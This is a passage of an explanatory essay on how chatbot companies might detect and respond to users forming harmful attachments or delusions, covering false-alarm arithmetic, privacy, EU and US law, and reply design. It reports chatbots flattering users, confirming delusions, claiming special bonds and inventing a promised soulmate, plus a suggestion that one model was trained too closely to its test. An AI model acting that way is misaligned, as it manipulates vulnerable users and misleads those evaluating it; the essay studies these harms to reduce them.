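The base rate does not measure damage to anyone's life, and OpenAI warns that its initial estimates may change materially. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no newer rate.

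The true rate may also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions rose over that period. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, users had begun to confide more, or different people had started leaving ratings.

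The table below varies the base rate and the false-alarm rate (the share of unharmed users flagged). It still assumes the sign catches 80 percent of harmed users.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.15% | 54.6% | 10.7% | 2.3% |
| 1.5% | 92.4% | 54.9% | 19.6% |

The same detector could be right about more than half of the people it flags or almost none of them, so a company that says only that its detector catches 80 percent of cases has told us very little. With 900 million weekly users, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean about 9 million mistaken flags a week.

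Showing that a false-alarm rate is as low as 1 percent also takes a lot of data. Anthropic's researchers compared Claude Opus 4.5's severity ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 percent of the time. That is good enough for describing broad patterns, which was the researchers' purpose. But a detector could raise no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations and still have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 6 percent.

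Rarer outcomes are even harder to identify accurately. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that base rate, the same conversation sign would have a positive predictive value of 5.3 percent.

### What happened when doctors tried to predict suicide

Psychiatrists face the same problem when they try to predict suicide, and they have tested many more models. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pooled 53 studies. The models identified 45 to 82 percent of the people who went on to harm themselves, and correctly classified 91 to 95 percent of those who did not as low risk. In the groups studied, 6 to 17 percent of the people flagged as high risk went on to harm themselves. In populations where suicide and self-harm are rare, that share would be about 0.1 percent.

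Those models had likelihood ratios of 6.5 to 9.9, so the ratio of 80 we assumed for the conversation sign is very optimistic. With a ratio of 10, only about 1.5 percent of the flagged users in our million would be harmed. The conversation sign might do better than the suicide models because they predict a future act, whereas a conversation may show an attachment that already exists. But hospitals and coroners record suicides and serious self-harm, while there is no agreed test for harmful attachment, so a company might never find out how often its detector was wrong.

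Researchers usually summarize such models with the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide* reports an AUC of 0.858 for a model that predicted suicide attempts in the 90 days after a mental health visit. But when the researchers flagged the 1 percent of visits with the highest scores, they caught 18 percent of the attempts, and an attempt followed 11 percent of the flagged visits.

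That model used detailed information about the timing of events in patients' records, but it was only slightly more accurate than a simpler model that used less personal data. The simpler model detected 16 percent of the attempts, with a positive predictive value of 10 percent.

"Accuracy" can be even more misleading. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* cites a review of models from five countries. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 80 percent, but their predictions of future events were correct 1 percent of the time or less. In our example, a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.85 percent accurate.

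Some critics even say that sorting individual psychiatric inpatients by risk has no role in preventing suicide. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) quote this view in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* and describe a review in which all 35 prediction studies had either a high risk of bias or insufficient accuracy.

But a model with a low predictive value can still be worth using. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of American primary care that estimated how often a model has to be right to justify its cost. If flagged patients received a safety plan and telephone calls, the model was worth using when at least 0.8 percent of them would attempt suicide, or 0.07 percent would die by it. For a course of cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7 and 0.2 percent.

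A company can reason about its chatbot in the same way. The conversation sign flags about eight unharmed users for every harmed one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a harmed user more than eight times as much as it bothers an unharmed one. A slightly more careful reply could easily pass this test, but a message to the user's mother might not. A response to life transitions would have to help a harmed user 370 times as much as it bothers an unharmed one.

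Repeated false alarms also make warnings less effective. Clinicians who see too many begin to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue, and chatbot users could learn to skip past warnings in the same way.

### Make the product safer for everyone

The simplest policy is to ignore personal signals and change the chatbot for all users, for instance by making it less sycophantic. This policy flags nobody, so it creates no false alarms, stigma or new records about anyone's private life. It also protects people who hide their troubles. If a better model halved the rate of harm, it would spare 750 of the 1,500 harmed users. The conversation sign identifies 1,200 of the 1,500, so a response to it would have to work for 63 percent of those 1,200 to prevent as much harm.

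The halving is only an assumption, and ordinary training may not achieve it. Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to give a disempowering reply, such as making a moral decision for the user. They kept the 360 most likely to do so, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then scored the replies with a preference model, the kind companies use in training, which had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share that were disempowering. A company that wants a safer product will probably have to train specifically against disempowering replies.

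Some changes also help one user but harm another. A chatbot that refuses to play a character would be safer for someone who believes the character is real, but useless to a novelist who wants help voicing one. If it became colder toward everyone, a widower might no longer feel heard when he talks to it.

The policy is also impossible to follow literally, because a chatbot has to respond to what people write. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model's reply says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers ways to calm down, and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. A chatbot should not treat such a message as an ordinary question about aircraft. Supporters of the policy can accept that the chatbot should answer each message with care, and still insist that the company not score users or keep notes about them.

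### Respond only to what the user discloses

People who tell a friend about a divorce expect the friend to remember it. It would be strange, and perhaps unkind, for a chatbot to suggest a romantic weekend to someone who has just said that his wife left him. Under this policy, the chatbot considers what users tell it about their lives and never guesses at the rest, so users can leave out anything they want it to ignore.

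However, disclosures are too common to serve as an alarm. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarizes a New York Times report that users ask for life advice in about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those conversations, or around 7 percent of the total, concern relationships and other problems between people.

Users also disclose things for a particular purpose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should be handled according to the expectations of the setting in which it was shared, so a patient who tells a doctor about a disease has not agreed to let an employer know. A widow who mentions her husband's death while asking how to close his bank account wants help with the bank. If the chatbot responds with a warning about emotional dependence, it has used her bereavement against her. She may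 also decide it is safer not to mention him again, and the chatbot would then have less information about her if she later became ill.

Disclosure works better when the user has agreed in advance to what will follow. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets users name someone for the company to alert if the user may be at serious risk of suicide. That person must accept the role. According to OpenAI, automated systems detect a possible danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before anyone sends a message. The feature does not cover emotional dependence or delusions. It could be extended to them, but people who are becoming convinced that their family is plotting against them may remove the contact, and those who feel well may never name one.

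### Respond to signs in the conversation

A policy based on signs such as asking the chatbot for permission to eat carries less stigma than one based on life events, and it should be more accurate. Such signs are much closer to the harm than a divorce is, and they reflect the person's own behavior rather than something that happened to them. Someone who loses a husband and uses a chatbot to plan the funeral would not be flagged, but a happily married man who believes that he and the chatbot have a cosmic mission might be.

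When the warning sign is something the chatbot wrote, such as a claim that nobody else understands the user, the company can treat the reply as a product fault.

Anthropic's researchers gave their raters instructions that show how to avoid some false alarms. Raters had to rely on what users said and did, and were not to treat heavy use, an enthusiastic style or a sensitive topic as evidence of a problem. They were told to judge reliance by what happens when the AI is unavailable, so a user who talks to Claude for hours but copes well without it does not count as dependent.

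The number of flagged conversations depends heavily on which sign is used. The researchers found about 31,000 conversations with moderate or severe signs of vulnerability, the category that includes life transitions and isolation, but only about 4,000 with comparable signs of attachment. The most severe cases of vulnerability usually involved several crises at once, such as illness, debt and an abusive partner.

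Gradual changes are harder to detect because the chatbot or the company needs a record of earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation if a serious concern comes up. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases, safe responses across conversations improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

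These notes currently cover only self-harm and harm to others. Extending them to harmful attachment would be technically easy but more intrusive. A threat of suicide is fairly clear, whereas a note that a user has grown too fond of a chatbot, or holds an odd belief, is an opinion about their character. It could also be wrong. The existing notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in one could affect how the chatbot treats someone in later conversations. EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and religious belief, and a note about a user's delusion could count as either.

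Clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies to sensitive messages were desirable, so a company can't settle every hard case by asking a psychiatrist.

### Infer life circumstances from data

A company could also try to infer that someone has lost a job or separated from a partner. For example, a user might start chatting on weekday mornings, ask about cheap apartments and stop mentioning a spouse. The company could then act early, before any strange belief has formed, and reach people who would never talk about their troubles. A positive predictive value of 0.27 percent might be enough for a response that costs very little. The telephone calls to suicidal patients were worth making at 0.07 percent, if they prevented deaths.

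But most harmful attachments are much less serious than a death, and having to infer transitions would further weaken an already weak signal. If the company correctly detected 70 percent of recent transitions and wrongly inferred one for 10 percent of people without one, it would flag about 340,000 of the million users. Of those flagged, 0.23 percent would be harmed. The suicide models also suggest that collecting more data might add little.

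This policy would invade users' privacy much more than the others. To find 798 harmed users, the company would have to examine the private lives of a million people and label hundreds of thousands of them as divorced, bereaved or unemployed. Some of the labels would be wrong, and users could not correct labels they did not know about. Other labels would reveal things users had not yet told their families.

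Stigma would also be hard to avoid. People may already treat a bereaved woman as fragile. If her chatbot became guarded or kept sending her to a therapist, it would be treating her grief as a warning sign, although well over 99 percent of people in her position come to no harm.

### When a detector of vulnerable moments becomes a sales tool

A company that knows which users are newly alone also knows who might pay for a companion app. In 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked document in which Facebook said it could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. Whatever the document's purpose, it shows how easily information about distress could become valuable to advertisers.

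A product team can exploit lonely users without planning to. If the team wants people to come back, it may test dozens of small changes and keep the ones that work. A system with access to a label for lonely users could learn that they return more often when the chatbot says it missed them. Anthropic found that users rated conversations that could distort their beliefs more favorably than average, which suggests that ordinary satisfaction measures would not reveal the problem.

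A conversation sign could also be misused, since a company could use it to list strongly attached users, who are unlikely to cancel. The risk is lower if the sign affects only the current reply and the company stores nothing. If the company does keep a record, its advertising and user growth staff should have no access to it, and outsiders should be able to verify this. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but it does not say how long it keeps them.

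### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of this exploitation. Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The system must also aim to materially distort the person's behavior, or actually do so, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and penalties became available six months later. Pingen (2025) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's annual global turnover.

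The AI Act's protection for people in a "specific" social or economic situation probably doesn't cover someone who has just divorced. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets such a situation as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may count, even though they can pass. Loneliness and grievances do not, because anyone can experience them, and the same reasoning seems to exclude divorce and bereavement. Of the usual turning points among Lofland and Stark's converts, only losing a job is clearly a candidate.

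Children have stronger protection because age is one of the listed vulnerabilities. The guidelines give the example of a system that simulates human emotion in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment in children.

A different part of the law may protect lonely adults. Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whoever the victim is. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behavior. The ban applies even if the company doesn't intend the harm, but only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) does not have this condition. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum describes the goal of both bans as protecting people's ability to decide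 for themselves.

Both bans prohibit harmful exploitation, not the detection of vulnerable people, so a company could infer that a user has lost a job and use this to offer help with a budget. It could probably also show a grieving user an advertisement for a holiday, since an unwanted holiday is unlikely to count as significant harm. The guidelines do not bind courts, which may interpret the law differently.

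The guidelines also say that a company isn't responsible for harm from events in a user's personal life that it doesn't know about and could not reasonably foresee. Inferring users' divorces would make this defense harder to argue, which gives companies a reason not to collect the information. The defense would also be much weaker for a company that ignored obvious signs in its chatbot's conversations.

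### Brainwashing, deprogramming and belief as a symptom

In the 1970s, many American parents came to believe that groups such as the Unification Church had brainwashed their adult children. Some hired "deprogrammers", the best known of whom was Ted Patrick. Deprogrammers often abducted a convert, held them in a house or motel room, and argued with them for days until they renounced the group.

The theory made it almost impossible for converts to defend themselves. If they said they had joined freely and were happy, a deprogrammer could take this as proof of how thoroughly the group controlled them, and he could treat giving up the faith as proof of recovery. In a 1982 paper, the sociologists Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony called this the medicalization of unpopular religions, because it turned a dispute about belief into a question of illness.

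Some judges accepted the theory at first. In 1977, a California court put five adult members of the Unification Church under their parents' temporary legal control so that deprogrammers could work on them. An appeals court overturned the order. It found no evidence that the five were unable to look after themselves and objected that upholding the order would require a judge to decide whether their faith was genuine.

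Professional support for the theory weakened in the next decade. In 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report on manipulative persuasion from a task force led by the psychologist Margaret Singer, saying the report lacked scientific rigor. The board said it did not have enough information to take a position on the theory itself. Jason Scott, a young man who belonged to a Pentecostal church, a less unusual group than the Unification Church, was held captive by deprogrammers for several days at his mother's request. In 1995, a jury awarded him nearly $5 million.

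People who favored intervention had serious reasons to worry that waiting for proof of harm could mean acting too late. Parents had watched their children leave college, hand over their savings and cut off old friends within weeks. Relatives of Peoples Temple members had warned officials about the group for more than a year before November 1978, when more than 900 members died at Jonestown in Guyana, most by poison.

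The legal scholar Richard Delgado made a more careful argument in 1977. A person can consent only if they know what they are agreeing to and can think clearly about it, and he argued that some recruits never met both conditions at once. When they arrived, they could think clearly, but the group hid its identity and demands. By the time they learned the truth, exhaustion and constant pressure had weakened their judgment. If he was right, respecting their choice did not protect their freedom, because they had never chosen freely. Some former members agreed and were grateful to their deprogrammers. One of them, Steven Hassan, left the Unification Church through deprogramming and later favored voluntary counseling over force.

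Barker found that nine in ten workshop guests did not join, which is strong evidence against the idea that the Church's methods were irresistible. It is weaker evidence against Delgado, who needed to show only that the methods impaired some people's judgment. The gratitude of former members is not very good evidence for deprogramming either. In the 1980s, researchers such as James Lewis found that people who had been deprogrammed were more likely to say they had been brainwashed than people who had left on their own. The deprogrammed members may have learned this explanation from their deprogrammers.

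In 1988, the California Supreme Court allowed two former members of the Unification Church to sue it for fraud because recruiters had concealed their affiliation with the church. A court could therefore act against harmful recruitment by deciding whether the recruiters had lied, without deciding whether the members' beliefs were true or their minds were sound.

The equivalent for a chatbot is to look at what it said and what is happening in the user's life. Whatever the user believes, not sleeping, stopping a prescribed medicine or giving away savings is a much better reason to intervene than a belief that AI is conscious or that the dead send messages. Those beliefs are a poor reason because many healthy people hold them. A company should also be wary of any detector that counts a user's denial as further evidence of a delusion.

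The comparison with deprogramming has limits. A chatbot that declines to confirm a conspiracy theory is not holding anyone captive, and a company has more right to change its own product than parents have to abduct an adult. Psychosis is also a real illness, and some users with AI-reinforced beliefs have it. The history of deprogramming is therefore a strong argument against coercion and against treating strange beliefs as proof of illness, but a weak argument against a careful reply.

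### Which signals to use

A company should begin with the chatbot's own behavior. The company can correct flattery, claims of a unique bond and confirmation of delusions without identifying vulnerable users, so it does not matter how common such users are. This also avoids most privacy and stigma problems.

Signs in a user's messages can justify a more careful reply in the same conversation, even if the chatbot misreads nine users out of ten, as long as the reply would also be reasonable for those nine. These signs alone do not justify contacting a relative or restricting an account. Either step should require specific evidence of danger, review by a trained person and, except in an emergency, the user's prior agreement. Keeping notes beyond one conversation needs more justification than a careful reply but less than these steps. Such notes could help with beliefs that grow over several weeks,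 but companies should first show how often they are wrong.

A chatbot should use a disclosed divorce or bereavement to understand what the user is asking for, and should not count it toward a risk score. If a user reports going days without sleep and receiving secret messages, the chatbot has good reason to respond to those signs, with or without a divorce or bereavement.

Inferring life events that users have not mentioned is the hardest policy to defend. It would flag hundreds of unharmed people for each harmed one and create a list that advertisers would want.

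## Choose the response and test whether it helps

A careful reply should address whatever keeps the attachment going. In the adapted conversion model, that could be the loss of outside ties, the amount of contact with the chatbot, its agreement with the user, or the bond the user feels with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that relate to all four, though their models don't always follow them.

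### Keep other people involved

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, prohibits models from forming relationships that undermine a user's desire or capacity for human relationships. In one example, a user who feels misunderstood is thinking of dropping all their friends. In the approved reply, the chatbot accepts that a short break can be fine, warns that talking to nobody could make the user lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. In the prohibited reply, the chatbot agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on it.

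Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long statement of how Claude should act and why. It says that Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support, and it accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard suits a programmer who doesn't want to learn how the code works. It works less well for someone who believes that she and the chatbot share a destiny, because she may endorse her dependence wholeheartedly.

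The conversion research suggests making the advice more specific. Friends can't object to conversations they don't know about, so asking "Would you show your sister what we've been discussing?" should help more than a general suggestion to see people. But the sister may be the person the user moved away from, or she may love the idea rather than object to it.

In a comment on *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a reader objects that discouraging attachment may hurt people with no other ties. The chatbot could help these people find a choir or a newcomers' group. In the Canadian trial with first-semester students, texting another new student reduced loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not.

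Referring everyone to a therapist is a poor substitute for choosing a response that suits the person. Askell and colleagues worry that a rule of always recommending professional help, even when it isn't in the person's interest, could teach Claude to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

OpenAI's trusted contact feature alerts another person, but only for a serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the alert gives a general reason and leaves out the conversation, which protects the user's privacy. But if OpenAI extended the feature to delusions, the contact would know that something was wrong but not what the user believed, so they might not know what to question.

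### Make the contact less intensive

ChatGPT shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminders are a minor interruption that users can ignore, which makes false alarms tolerable but probably also limits the benefit. They also miss someone who talks for an hour every night but never has a long session. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard-affiliated hospital, told CBS News that many of the bad outcomes followed prolonged use, when messages ran into the thousands. Someone who chats only briefly each evening can still send that many in a month.

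A weekly total would show that pattern, but hours alone are a weak signal. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had used AI more each day did not benefit more from stopping than people who had used it less.

The chatbot's wording can also prolong a conversation. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people, the chatbot rightly says that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace it. But it also offers to be there anytime and ends by asking why talking to it feels easier. A lonely user could easily take that as an invitation to continue. It might be better to leave out the question and let the conversation end.

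A chatbot that ends a conversation with someone in danger could leave them alone when they need help. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should never quit a conversation about mental health. A company that wants shorter conversations therefore has to make an exception for emergencies, which a fixed time limit would not provide.

Torous also suggests resetting the chatbot's memory to make its replies less personal. This could stop an idea from carrying over into every new conversation. But the user should decide, because someone who discovers that the company has erased months of shared history may be distressed or conclude that somebody wanted to suppress it.

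### Decline to confirm the belief

Under OpenAI's rules, the model should affirm what a user feels without affirming an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. If a user calmly says that television newscasters can read his thoughts, the model asks, in the approved reply, whether he has ever thought something that they did not mention. If he is upset and asks why they are targeting him, the model says that stress can cause such experiences and suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts. When a user who has gone two nights without sleep wants a flight to Iceland to "connect the final dots", the model should encourage resting and talking to someone close instead of searching for flights.

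The question about the newscasters is good because it prompts the user to look for evidence against the belief. But the approved reply opens with the statement that he seems to have noticed a strong link. A plainer opening would be safer, since a person hoping for confirmation may remember only that statement.

A chatbot can also be too sceptical. Coworkers sometimes leave people out of lunch, and some people are being followed. When the chatbot can't know whether a suspicion is true, it should say so and discuss how the user could find out. But it can flatly deny that an aircraft is stealing someone's thoughts.

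Events sometimes disprove a belief without any argument. Micky Small's spiral ended only when the soulmate her chatbot had promised failed to appear for the second time. Ideally, the chatbot would not have invented the soulmate, but before either date it could still have asked her what she would conclude if nobody came.

It is difficult for a model to change course late in a conversation. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a test in which the company gave its models older conversations, some of which may have been sycophantic, and had them write the next reply. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 37 percent. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models would fail a deluded user. The company attributes the differences to a trade-off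 between warmth and disagreement. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing.

Later training may have helped. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model. But the safer model still continues from the old model's messages, and Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence on what it wrote next. Starting a new conversation may therefore help more than changing the model.

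### Stay warm without claiming a special bond

When a user says they are developing romantic feelings for the chatbot, OpenAI's approved reply is that closeness is natural and fine as long as it doesn't harm the user's relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters. In the prohibited reply, the chatbot claims a special connection and says it sees the user "like they never could". *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, describes the aim as a warm personality that doesn't seek emotional bonds. The assistant would have no invented past, romantic interests or fear of death.

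A company could overdo this and make the chatbot cold. A small reduction in warmth could also increase attachment, since the moderately relationship-seeking versions created the most attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The safest change is probably to remove specific false claims, such as "I have waited for you", and keep the chatbot friendly.

### A divorced user and a shared mission

Ruth, an invented user, is newly divorced and has moved to a town where she knows nobody. In her first week she asks a chatbot how to change the address on her car insurance, and mentions the divorce. The chatbot should help with the insurance. Knowing about the divorce, it can avoid suggesting that her husband sign the form, but it has no reason to warn her about anything.

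By the third week she talks to the chatbot for an hour every night and calls this the best part of her day. She is going through a life transition, has few outside ties and now uses the chatbot fairly intensively, but she is probably still fine. The chatbot can ask about the neighbor who lent her a ladder and say good night when she does, as it should with any user.

In the fifth week she writes that it can't be chance that she moved here and found the chatbot, and that the two of them are meant to teach people to be honest. The chatbot should change how it responds at this message, because this is the first time she has stated a belief about it that it can't truthfully accept, and its answer could strengthen the belief.

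| Reply | What the chatbot could write | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | "I feel it too. Nobody else could have started this with me." | Confirms the mission, claims feelings and makes other people seem less important |
| Abrupt refusal | "I can't discuss this. Please contact a mental health professional." | Avoids confirming the mission, but may humiliate her or send her to a more agreeable chatbot |
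| Better | "These talks have clearly helped you through a hard month. But I'm a program. I don't have a mission, and I didn't choose you. Honesty obviously matters to you, though. What would you like to do about it, and have you told anyone else about this?" | Rejects the false part, keeps the reasonable part and brings in another person |

The refusal may also strengthen Ruth's belief, since she could decide that the company is silencing her partner. In Lofland and Stark's study, a letter from a soldier's mother strengthened his belief. The better reply may fail too, since Ruth might ignore the denial and answer only the question about honesty. The chatbot would then have to repeat the denial without turning every later conversation into an argument about it.

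If she answers that she was joking and wants to start a blog, the chatbot should help with the blog and drop the subject. If she writes a week later that she is sleeping three hours a night, has told her sister not to call and is about to resign from her job, it should respond much more firmly. It should say that it sees her lack of sleep more as a danger to her health than as a sign of a mission. It should also ask her to call her sister that evening and see a doctor soon, and decline to draft the resignation letter. If she seems to be in immediate danger, it should direct her to emergency help.

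The divorce alone should not trigger any of this. If it did, Ruth would have received a warning about emotional dependence when she was only sorting out her car insurance. A married man who has lived in the same town for 30 years should get much the same reply if he writes the same message about a mission.

### What the law requires

American companion-chatbot laws mostly concern suicide and children. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general chatbot that people also confide in is probably covered. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation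 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York similarly requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, this applies to users of every age, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day. The notice could help someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, but Ms. A became ill even though she understood how language models work.

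China's measures go furthest in addressing dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. If a user's life is at risk, or they face a major loss of property, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Fines are small, at most about $30,000. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that the measures came into force in July.

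| Law | Status in December 2026 | Signals it names | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force; annual reports begin in July 2027 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm; a user the company knows is a minor | Referral to a crisis service; for minors, a break reminder at least every three hours |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm; three hours of continued use | Referral to a crisis service; notice that the chatbot is not human, also given when a session starts |
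| New York's law on minors | Signed in October 2026; begins 1 January 2027 | A user who is under 18 or whose age is unchecked | No "unsafe" companion features |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Signs of excessive dependence; extreme emotion; danger to life or property | Reminders that the content is AI-generated and of time spent, every two hours; calming replies; emergency contact |

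China's measures exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions. That could leave a gap, because most of the British adults who used AI for company or support used a general chatbot. Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age. A law requiring companies to act on "excessive dependence" would still need to define it, and a company that feared a fine might warn far too many people.

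Children get much stronger protection. New York's new law bans a dozen kinds of chatbot feature for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Its definition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), is not limited to products sold as companions. In September 2026, California passed laws that limit chatbot sessions and require developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18.

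The companies have set their own limits too. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and parents with a linked account can receive alerts about acute distress. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18 and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Age is easier to defend than divorce as a signal because it doesn't reveal a private misfortune, though checking it can require users to hand over sensitive data.

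### When a company retires the chatbot

When a company retires a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2026, anyone attached to that model loses the relationship on a date the company chose. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder about saying goodbye after only four weeks of short conversations, so a person who has confided in one model for a year may grieve much more. If they dropped their friends during that year, they may have nobody to talk to about it.

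Losing access to a chatbot may also do some good. Reports of spiralism declined when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. People in Zhao and colleagues' trial became slightly less lonely without AI, though they knew they would get it back.

Providers in China must notify users before ending a service, unless that is impossible. Replacing one model with another in the same app might not count as ending a service, although an attached user could feel the loss just as strongly. A company could announce the date of the change, let users keep a copy of their conversations and tell them where to find human support. It should not let the old model claim to be afraid of dying or the new one pretend to be the old one.

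How much notice users should get depends on why the model is being withdrawn. Several weeks would give them time to adjust to a routine replacement. If the model is confirming users' delusions, keeping it available for several more weeks could do more harm than withdrawing it suddenly.

### Support from people who have been through it

The Human Line Project runs online support groups for affected users and for their friends and relatives, with more than 300 members in all. Etienne Brisson founded it in April 2025 after a family member had a delusion involving AI. Micky Small and Chad Nicholls are now moderators.

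These groups can provide outside ties to people who know what such conversations are like. A new member doesn't have to explain why a chatbot seemed believable, and the others can question the belief without treating the person as crazy. Nicholls began to doubt his own project after seeing a television report about Allan Brooks, whose experience sounded familiar. Converts tend to refuse comparisons, so meeting someone who claims almost the same cosmic discovery may be more persuasive than hearing that the discovery is false. A chatbot could also mention such cases, though nobody appears to have tested whether this helps.

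A support group can't replace treatment for someone who is psychotic or suicidal. It may also lead members to explain what happened to them in the same way, much as deprogrammed converts were more likely to say they had been brainwashed. A shared explanation may be comforting, but researchers who recruit from these groups should allow for its effect on members' accounts. They should also remember that people who found the group unhelpful have probably left.

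### What companies have measured so far

OpenAI's published tests mostly grade the chatbot's replies. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated test rated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as following the company's rules 97 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the previous version. On conversations about delusions, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI also estimates that replies breaking its rules on emotional reliance fell by about 80 percent in actual use.

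Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, judging that the new model gave 42 percent fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance than GPT-4o did, and 39 percent fewer about serious mental health symptoms. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* suggests that the jump from 27 to 92 percent came from training too closely to the test. The two comparisons used different older models, so their results needn't match, but the clinicians' figures are probably the better guide because they depend less on the company's scoring.

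Anthropic tested its models by having one Claude model play a user and another grade the conversation. Its 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as an area where the company's safeguards needed strengthening, and a short test can miss that weakness.

All these results concern what the chatbot wrote. Ruth could receive an excellent reply and ignore it, or feel so ashamed that she tells nobody. Researchers have to follow users over time to find out whether the replies help.

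### A trial that follows the users

Researchers could randomly assign users to the current chatbot or to one that gives the new replies. They should assign people rather than single conversations, because memory would carry the effect of one conversation into the next. Both groups should get the same emergency help. Researchers should ask about the outcomes at the start, after one month and after three months.

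| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | The user rates from 0 to 100 how sure they are, and says whether they have acted on the belief | They may stop mentioning it to the chatbot but still believe it |
| Distress | A standard questionnaire, plus hours of sleep | Distress may rise for a while as a comforting belief weakens |
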